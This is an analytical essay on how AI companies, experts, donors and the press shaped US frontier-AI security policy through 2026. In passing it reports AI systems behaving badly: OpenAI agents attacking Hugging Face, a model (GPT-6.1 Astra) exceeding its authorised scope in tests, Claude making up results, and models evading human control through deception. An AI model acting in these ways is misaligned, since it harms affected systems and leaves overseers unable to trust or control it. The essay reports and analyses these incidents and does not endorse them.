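Evidence from a private meeting at Microsoft supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a capable model. An engineer asked whether it lived up to the hype and a manager answered "Yes", according to ProPublica's account of the recorded meeting, carried by Techdirt. Microsoft had agreed to invest in Anthropic, but the manager had little reason to exaggerate to colleagues who had to repair the flaws. Together with AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs, this makes it hard to dismiss Mythos as a second GPT-2, though it does not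 settle whether restricting the model was the best response.

On 29 April, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan to expand vetted defenders' access to its security models, with stricter checks for the more powerful ones. OpenAI rejected the idea of limiting such tools to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that attackers could already do real harm with mid-tier models.

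While Anthropic was in dispute with the Trump administration, OpenAI planned to extend its cyber program to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive for vetted users while Anthropic was still "in limbo" with the government. Both companies warned officials of the same danger, but each recommended the remedy that suited its own sales approach.

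### Danger levels that companies define

OpenAI's scale comes from its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" for hacking if it removes an important bottleneck for attackers, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that coming models might reach High. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

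A company may assign a model a level because tests demonstrated the ability, or because they failed to rule it out. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution. In August, before it placed Astra at Critical, it said only that it could not rule out that level. Such caution is sensible when a company is deciding how many safeguards to use, but an official who hears that a model has "reached" a level may reasonably think that tests demonstrated the ability.

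Governments have built on companies' own risk scales. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company could choose its own. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain their thresholds. Such rules make companies' reasoning public, and developers know their models better than legislators do. However, the rules also let companies decide much of the standard they must meet.

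The companies can also change the consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic was able to withdraw the pledge even if officials had relied on it.

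The US government has begun to set its own threshold. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA use a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered", as The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* explains. Developers lose some control over how danger is defined, but outsiders still can't check the definition.

### The language of a race

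When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, the largest developers described AI as a contest between nations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's reference to a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Their companies could therefore use both of the narratives Nathan Sears distinguished, one about humanity and one about the nation.

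OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed the need to stay ahead of China, but they drew different policy conclusions from it. OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks and tighten controls on chip exports.

Abiri, a law professor, calls the case for fewer rules the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it:

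- a country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead;
- regulation seriously slows innovation;
- speed adds more to security than the lost oversight takes away.

He thinks all three are false. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads on benchmarks are short, though a short lead might still matter if a country could use it to gain a lasting military advantage. His case against the second relies partly on research about environmental rules, which may not apply to AI. He is more convincing when he observes that companies that want less oversight benefit when officials come to see oversight as unpatriotic.

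### The charge of self-interest

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Vice President JD Vance had suggested in February that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, complaining that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wants (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

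This is economically plausible. Suppose a law requires tests that cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but all of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. Rules that forbid developers to publish the weights of a powerful model would hurt open-model companies even more, since publishing the weights is how they compete. But such laws would give Anthropic little protection from its most important rivals, Google and OpenAI, which can also pay.

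Government contracts are a weaker motive than they may seem. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), so the full $200 million would have been about 1% of it. Anthropic later refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

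An AI developer may gain more from its relationships with security agencies than from their contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to the company's security models. Agencies that depend on a developer for their defences may find it harder to doubt its claims about the threat.

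A company that wants regulation to keep out start-ups has to ask for rules, which conflicts with wanting lighter regulation for itself. Critics who accuse AI companies of both motives need to say which rule they mean. Otherwise they can treat any statement as self-serving, and the charge becomes as hard to refute as the weaker versions of securitisation theory.

### Statements that cost something

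A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it would have acted the same way if it did not believe in the danger. The more a company gives up by acting, the less likely that is. The test could apply to several actions companies took in 2026.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it again stopped training its most capable models. It then abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

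Developers also called for the whole industry to slow down. R&D World reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause because AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

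| Act | Cost to the company | Why an unconvinced company might do the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing the espionage report | Its safeguards look weak | Its model looks powerful, and defenders want one too |
| Restricting Mythos | Lost sales to the public | Scarcity attracts attention and large customers |
| Pausing training | Lost time against rivals | Another incident could bring lawsuits |
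| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost revenue | An agent that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product |
| Calling for a joint slowdown | Little unless rivals agree | If everyone slows down, the leaders keep their lead |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Less control over what others learn | A voluntary scheme may head off a stricter law |

Shelving a model and pausing training are the strongest evidence of sincerity in the table, and the call for a joint slowdown is the weakest. But after the attack on Hugging Face, even a firm unconcerned about human extinction could have shelved a model or paused training because it judged that releasing an unreliable agent was too risky for its business. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing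 practices and that the company called the suit unfair.

The test also doesn't measure accuracy. Joshua Lederberg seems to have been sincere about bioterrorism, but he overestimated how soon other terrorists would follow Aum Shinrikyo. Amodei could likewise believe everything he writes and be wrong. A warning can also be true even if the company loses little by making it or profits from the danger it describes.

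### Critics with something to sell

Some companies and investors that reject the warnings have as much at stake as those that issue them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Two months earlier, Nvidia had warned that new limits on exports to China would cost it up to $5.5 billion. If officials accept that frontier AI is a security threat, Nvidia is likely to sell fewer chips abroad.

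Nvidia has mixed interests. It sells chips to the developers that issue the warnings, and in 2025 it agreed to invest in Anthropic. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* lists Nvidia as a member of Project Glasswing. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which distributes open models, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026).

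LeCun attacked the espionage report while working at Meta, which had given away the weights of its main models for years. He argues in The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* that companies use dubious studies to win rules that would shut out open models. Meta's interests can't fully explain his opinion, because he was reportedly preparing to leave the company by then and had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Lee (2025) notes in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a former official. Investors in start-ups have an obvious reason to dislike rules that favour large companies.

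These reassurances are weaker evidence of sincerity than a shelved model, because a company that sells chips or publishes open models loses almost nothing by saying that the danger is small. A warning from such a company would be more informative, and Amazon came close to providing one. It had invested billions in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models, yet Lawfare reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about those models to the government. That was bad for Amazon's investment, although Amazon also develops its own models.

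### OpenAI's blueprint of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals for governments. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief advantage, a "defender's window", before advanced hacking tools become widely available. It cites its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

OpenAI asks governments to require everyone who develops, runs, builds products on or uses frontier models to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity, help modernise old defences and strengthen public institutions. Its wider programme covers transparency, official testing before release and ways to slow development so that safety can keep up. OpenAI promised that detailed proposals on slowing development would follow. Broadband Breakfast reports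 that the day before, OpenAI had written to California's governor in support of "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits.

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI had wanted cooperation to be voluntary. The company now asked for legal duties that would apply to itself, after an incident that had made some new duties likely anyway. Most of the requests are for ordinary regulation and public spending, without special secrecy or emergency powers. By the stricter definitions of securitisation, a government could adopt them without treating AI as a security threat.

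They would still create demand for what OpenAI sells, since one aim is to give defenders advanced AI. Many of its allies would benefit too. More than 100 organisations signed an earlier open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, and dozens of them, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, sell security products.

Defenders may not be short of tools for finding flaws. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo* (2026) looked at Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help maintain open-source software. On 25 October it listed 1,995 possible flaws in 68 projects, 1,316 of which still had no fix. OpenAI does mention underfunded maintenance in its blueprint. If repairs are the bottleneck, paying more people to make them might do more good than another subscription to a model.

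### What a company statement can prove

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. According to Mint's opinion article *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, the National Security Agency then told businesses to fix the flaws at once or take their sites offline, and Canada, Britain and at least seven other countries took government websites down as a precaution. OpenAI gained from the publicity, but this mattered little because specialists could check the code for the flaws.

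The espionage report is at the other extreme, since only Anthropic had the logs of what the attackers did with Claude. Anthropic's account became somewhat more plausible that October, when Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used AI to attack hundreds of organisations. But Microsoft sells both AI and security products, and a group can use AI without leaving 80–90% of the work to it. More company announcements could not settle how much of the work Claude did, but independent investigators with access to the logs could.

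A company's statement is usually good evidence of what the company wanted others to believe, and an admission that hurts the company is good evidence that the event happened. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude made up results deserves more trust than its generalisation about rival models in the same report. Forecasts deserve even less trust, because a company can make them without revealing the data behind them.

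The date on a statement also shows what officials could have known at the time, but not whether they read it, believed it or acted because of it. Murphy responded publicly to Anthropic's report, but most officials leave no such record.

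## Expert, think tank and press influence: who persuaded whom

Officials rarely record whose argument changed their minds, so researchers and journalists have to reconstruct influence from indirect signs. There are five common ones, and each can have an innocent explanation:

- Someone outside government wrote part of an official text. This is the most direct sign, but officials may have asked for the draft after deciding what they wanted.
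- A donor with an interest in the outcome paid for the adviser or the research. But donors look for people who already agree with them, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind.
- A person moved from a think tank or company into government. Officials also tend to hire people whose views they share.
- The advice came before the decision. Dates can rule an explanation out, but an earlier date doesn't show that anyone took the advice.
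- The same idea or phrase appears in the advice and the official text. Both writers may have taken it from somewhere else.

In November 2025, a draft executive order against state AI laws included a provision on interstate commerce. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* points out that the provision closely resembles an idea that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The wording and dates are consistent with the firm having influenced the draft, but White House lawyers could have come up with the provision themselves, since lawyers who want to overturn a state regulation routinely argue that it interferes with interstate commerce. An unusual phrase or a mistake that appeared in both texts would be much better evidence of influence.

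### The National Security Commission and RAND

In 2018 Congress gave one group of outsiders an official role by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business, which all sell computing services to the government. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete in AI and recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

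Congress wrote some of the commission's recommendations into annual defence laws, which is good evidence of influence. The commission's effect on the White House is harder to judge. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and the country needed as large a lead as possible. He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. A month later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan was clearly in touch with Schmidt's circle, but he was not simply repeating the commission's advice, because he went further than it had.

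RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, was more directly involved in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee published, RAND openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that it had helped draft it. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which covered safety and security. A RAND spokesman described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. He also said that RAND exists to research important topics and share its work, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

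The letter also claims that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The match is inconclusive because the order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and could include many people's ideas. RAND's admission is better evidence. It shows that RAND affected the text, but not that RAND persuaded the White House to issue an order.

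Jason Matheny served on the national security commission and then worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND as chief executive in 2022. Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts careers like his, in which experts carry a shared view of a problem from one institution to another. But his career would also make sense if officials already held that view and wanted a specialist who agreed with them.

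### Donors and fellows

Critics of RAND's role pointed to its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

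In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the fellows, had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

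Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that Open Philanthropy was pushing for a licensing system that only a few large companies could cope with. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a retelling of Politico's report in the partisan magazine The New American, quotes her as saying that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that his organisation was separate from Horizon, whose founders had worked as its consultants only until they could set up their own organisation. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows.

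Moskovitz did have a financial interest in one of the companies, Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. It also includes a reply from Ben Buchanan, an academic who had advised the Biden White House on AI, who said he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also hired AI experts under the law that let Buchanan join the government.

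Outside groups have long funded congressional advisers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship for scientists in Congress since 1973. To show that Horizon's fellows changed policy, a researcher would need to compare the offices that took them with similar offices that did not, before and after the fellows arrived. Even that comparison would be difficult, because a legislator who asks for an AI fellow probably cares about AI already. The licensing system that critics feared did not exist as of mid-2026. In his order of 2 June, Trump expressly ruled out using the order's voluntary review of new models to create one.

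### Two essays about state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its argument has several steps:

1. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.
2. Such systems would speed up AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
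3. The first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage.
4. AI companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies.
5. The US government will therefore take charge through some kind of national project, probably by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the government should do this, and critics objected to how his forecast and his recommendation support each other. He rules out a pause because the United States is in a race with China, but a pause could only work if the two countries stopped racing. Readers who accept that the race is unavoidable will then help make it unavoidable. Governments have misjudged races before, as in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour although the United States was ahead.

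The objection is fair to raise against the certainty of Aschenbrenner's essay, but it doesn't refute his forecast. If China is trying to steal American models, pointing this out did not create the danger. Critics would need to show that officials in either country acted differently because of such writing. The best candidate is a November 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison five months earlier, but many Americans would think first of the Manhattan Project when imagining a secret race for a powerful technology, so the commission may not have taken the idea from him.

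*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025. Its authors were Eric Schmidt; Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI; and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which was behind the 2023 statement on extinction. They proposed a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear strategy. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. They reasoned that no government would try because each would know its rivals would respond this way.

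The two essays differ on who should build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because they thought it would provoke the sabotage they described. They hoped rival states would restrain each other, while Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win. Both essays give military and intelligence agencies a leading role. Some of the authors also stood to gain from the attention, since Wang's company, Scale AI, had just won a defence contract and Aschenbrenner had started an investment fund focused on AI.

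### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

The policy researcher Anton Leicht responded a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He uses "securitisation" to mean any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial control to the national security community. This is broader than the standard definition, which requires an audience to accept that survival is at stake.

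He argues that predictions of this shift can cause it. In his account, prominent people announce that the security agencies will soon take over AI, and researchers and advocates who want to stay relevant rewrite their proposals in security terms. Money and draft policies follow, and people stop asking whether the agencies should take over and ask only how. He jokes, "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Britain had renamed its institute the month before, and the United States renamed its own that June.

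Leicht suspected that people had reasons besides sincere concern for making such predictions. AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors. Defence companies wanted contracts. Safety advocates had little hope of persuading Republicans to regulate AI as a commercial product, but might persuade them to make it safer as a strategic weapon. Others may have meant only that AI would be very important.

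He also thought the shift would be a mistake. Officials could dismiss outside experts by citing secret information, and the arrangement would be hard to undo. Military competition might encourage developers to cut corners on safety. But his main point was that little of it was happening yet, at least in public:

| Leicht's evidence in March 2025 | What happened by mid-2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Defence work on AI was a tiny part of the budget, with no large purchase of chips | The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers, but private money still paid for the models |
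| Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private computing project for OpenAI, in civilian terms | Trump signed an order stating that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations" |
| Even officials who warned about AI avoided proposing government control | Officials restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in June, then lifted the restrictions |
| Trump's allies in the technology industry opposed intervention | They delayed the June order and weakened it, but did not stop it |
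| Current models seemed to have little military value | The NSA began to judge which models have advanced hacking abilities |

He had also noted that the Chinese government treated AI much like cars and other favoured industries, and kept far less control over it than over its military contractors.

By his own definition, AI had become considerably more securitised in the United States by the summer of 2026. However, private companies still owned and developed the models, so the change fell far short of what Aschenbrenner had predicted.

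These events are weak evidence about whether predictions caused the shift. Leicht had said that an outside shock could overcome the barriers, and Claude Mythos Preview was such a shock. Officials reacted to a model that could find thousands of software flaws, and they might have done so even if nobody had written either essay. The order also omits each essay's most distinctive proposal, a national AI project in one and deterrence by sabotage in the other. The essays may still have made officials readier to see Mythos as a security problem, but the text of the order can't show whether they did.

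Leicht changed his emphasis. In 2025 he had wanted people to stop treating securitisation as inevitable. In July 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warned that intelligence agencies or the military could become "an easy fallback" if civilian agencies lacked the staff and expertise to respond to AI dangers. Leicht now wanted the government to build up its civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), before the next emergency.

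### One memo and one executive order

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, is a good test case for claims of influence because both its advice and the policy that followed are public. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino, made ten recommendations on frontier AI and national security. Their colleague Joe O'Brien posted it on 14 May 2026. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, said the same day that the order "advances several recommendations" from the memo.

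The full text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In the table, "partial" means the order has a provision with the same general aim, even if it uses a different agency or method.

| IAPS recommendation | Closest provision in the order | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Protect model weights and data centres from theft | A general aim of protecting intellectual property, with no action attached | None |
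| 2. Collect more intelligence on rivals' AI | Nothing | None |
| 3. Use AI to automate cyber defence | Programmes to expand AI-enabled defensive tools | Partial |
| 4. Automate research on safety and defence | A search for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | None |
| 5. Create a central hub for information on AI risks | A clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury | Partial |
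| 6. Gain access to companies' internal models | Voluntary access to some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | Partial |
| 7. Give AI agents identifiers so that agencies can track them | Nothing | None |
| 8. Invest in the science of testing and in independent testers | A classified benchmark for hacking ability | Partial |
| 9. Recruit experts and prepare for AI emergencies | More hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Partial |
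| 10. Give CAISI legal authority, more money and a wider remit | Nothing | None |

Five of the ten are partial matches and none are full matches. A stricter reader might reject numbers 8 and 9, since the benchmark has no role for independent testers and the hiring is for ordinary cybersecurity posts. A more generous reader might add numbers 1 and 4, so the count is between three and seven.

The details match less well, since none of the 23 specific actions that Rosen and Covino list under their ten headings appears in the order as they wrote it. They wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to run the information hub and CAISI to test the companies' internal models. The order names neither body. It gives the hub to the Treasury and lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered". They also asked for tests of loss of control, but the order deals only with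 hacking.

### Where else the ideas could have come from

All five partial matches have other plausible sources, most of them older than the memo. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the White House cyber office was working on a framework for the Pentagon to test models before government agencies used them. One of its sources said this work began before Anthropic announced Mythos. Axios also noted that many of the ideas under discussion were already in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

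Early access to models was not new either. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The same day, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a voluntary period of two or three weeks for CAISI to test a model before its release. Dean Ball had been an AI adviser in Trump's White House, so his proposal may have had a better chance of reaching the people drafting the order.

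FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) quotes Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne, who thought the clearinghouse "mirrors" an earlier proposal in the administration's own AI Action Plan for a centre to share information about AI threats. The hiring provision expands an existing federal programme. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* links the choice of the Treasury to the importance of protecting banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's personal involvement after Mythos.

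The dates make it unlikely that the memo started the process. The New York Times reported the planned order on 4 May, ten days before the memo came out (Bloomberg Government, *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports*, 2026). Trump first planned to sign on 21 May, a week after the memo. Pompilio, in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), found the signed text "nearly identical" to the draft that leaked on 22 May. IAPS staff may have given officials the same advice privately earlier. But Rosen and Covino open their memo by noting that the White House was already weighing executive action, so they may have been fitting their advice to the government's plans.

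The memo therefore probably had little effect on this order. Rosen and O'Brien do not claim otherwise. They write that the order advances some of their recommendations, which can be true even if nobody in the White House read the memo, and much of their response lists what the order leaves out.

### The telephone call

The best-documented case of persuasion in the order's history is David Sacks's telephone call to Trump on the morning of 21 May, the day the order was due to be signed (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Sacks had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. About three hours before the planned signing, the White House called off the ceremony, with some company executives already on their way to Washington. One official said Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order.

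Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory licensing, slow American companies down and help China. Trump then told reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later, he signed a version of the order that cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30. An account on longform.social, citing the New York Times, says that Sacks attended a White House meeting the day before the signing and backed the order once the period was shortened.

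Several facts suggest that Sacks influenced the reversal. The call came hours before it, Trump's explanation matched what Sacks had reportedly said, and the text then changed in the direction Sacks wanted. IAPS would have preferred the opposite change, since one of its researchers argued for longer access. But the account of the call comes from unnamed officials, who may have wanted someone to blame. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico for a conversation the previous evening, and mentions reports of another explanation, that the most senior AI executives could not attend the ceremony.

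Others had access to the White House too. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had met Anthropic's Dario Amodei in April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that White House staff had also described their early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to Trump in favour of compulsory testing, but he did not impose it.

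Even officials' accounts of the text can mislead. FedScoop reports that Bessent told the Senate the only change was a tighter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, from 90 days to 30. But the leaked draft already had the 30-day deadline, and the access period had shrunk instead. Senator Mark Warner said he had seen a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary", which the leaked one is not. Perhaps he and Bessent were thinking of earlier versions. If so, somebody had weakened the order before Sacks called.

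### What reporters uncovered

The public would know little of this without journalists. The New York Times and Axios revealed the planned order, Politico and Gizmodo published the draft, and several outlets described the argument inside the White House. ProPublica obtained the recording of Microsoft's private meeting about Mythos. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

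Most of the evidence about the danger, including the tests of Mythos and the details of the Hugging Face attack, came from companies and governments. Even the claim about the NSA's classified systems began with Warner, not a reporter. In these cases, reporters did more to spread and frame the claims than to produce the evidence.

People who leak drafts also have motives. An official can leak a draft order to alarm the industry if they oppose it, or to make a retreat embarrassing if they support it. Since readers seldom learn who the source was, a leaked draft is good evidence of what officials were considering but not of who was winning the argument.

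Some donors who worry about AI also support journalism about it. Open Philanthropy has funded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer. As with the congressional fellows, the funding may have increased coverage without affecting any reporter's conclusions.

### From "safety" to "security"

The official vocabulary did change. Biden called his 2023 order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The word "safety" does not appear in Trump's order of June 2026, and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk". The British and American testing institutes also dropped "safety" from their names.

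The shift from "safety" to "security" can make the change in policy look larger than it was. Trump's order puts early government access to new models under "security", but Biden's requirement that companies report their test results served much the same purpose under the heading of "safety and security". Trump's officials also had a political reason to avoid the word "safety", which they associated with the previous administration.

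It is harder to establish who changed their language first. The 2025 study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found large differences between institutions, but it can't show whether officials followed journalists or the reverse. To find out, a researcher could measure how often passages about AI in congressional hearings and newspaper articles use the language of safety or of security each month, after excluding names such as "Department of Homeland Security". If the change appeared in the press or in think tank papers months before it appeared in hearings, outside persuasion would be more likely. If it appeared everywhere within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the model itself would be the better explanation.

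## Official documents: the United States from 2023 to December 2026

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but can impose duties on private companies only under a power Congress has already granted. Both Joe Biden and Donald Trump faced this limit when they sought information about frontier models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report to the government, while Trump's June 2026 order relied on their cooperation.

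| Document | Danger named | What is under threat | Who gets the work | Signs of official status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Security, the economy and public health | Commerce Department | Directive, compulsory reports |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Misuse, loss of control and rival states | National security and the American lead | US AI Safety Institute, NSA, Energy Department | Directive, intelligence priority, secret annex |
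| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Rules that slow American companies down | American "dominance" | White House advisers | Directive |
| CAISI announcement, June 2025 | Misuse and foreign models | National security and innovation | CAISI | Existing body with a new name |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Rival states and misuse | The American lead | CAISI and many other agencies | Entry in a national strategy |
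| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Misuse for hacking | Government and private networks | NSA, Treasury, CISA | Directive, secret benchmark |
| Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | None | Nothing | White House science adviser | Directive on vocabulary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Technical systems and public safety | The companies | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Falling behind, AI incidents | American leadership and interests | Director of National Intelligence | Dedicated body |

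### Biden's order and memorandum

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 covered large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its definition of these models gave three examples of such dangers: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control therefore appeared in a presidential directive almost three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

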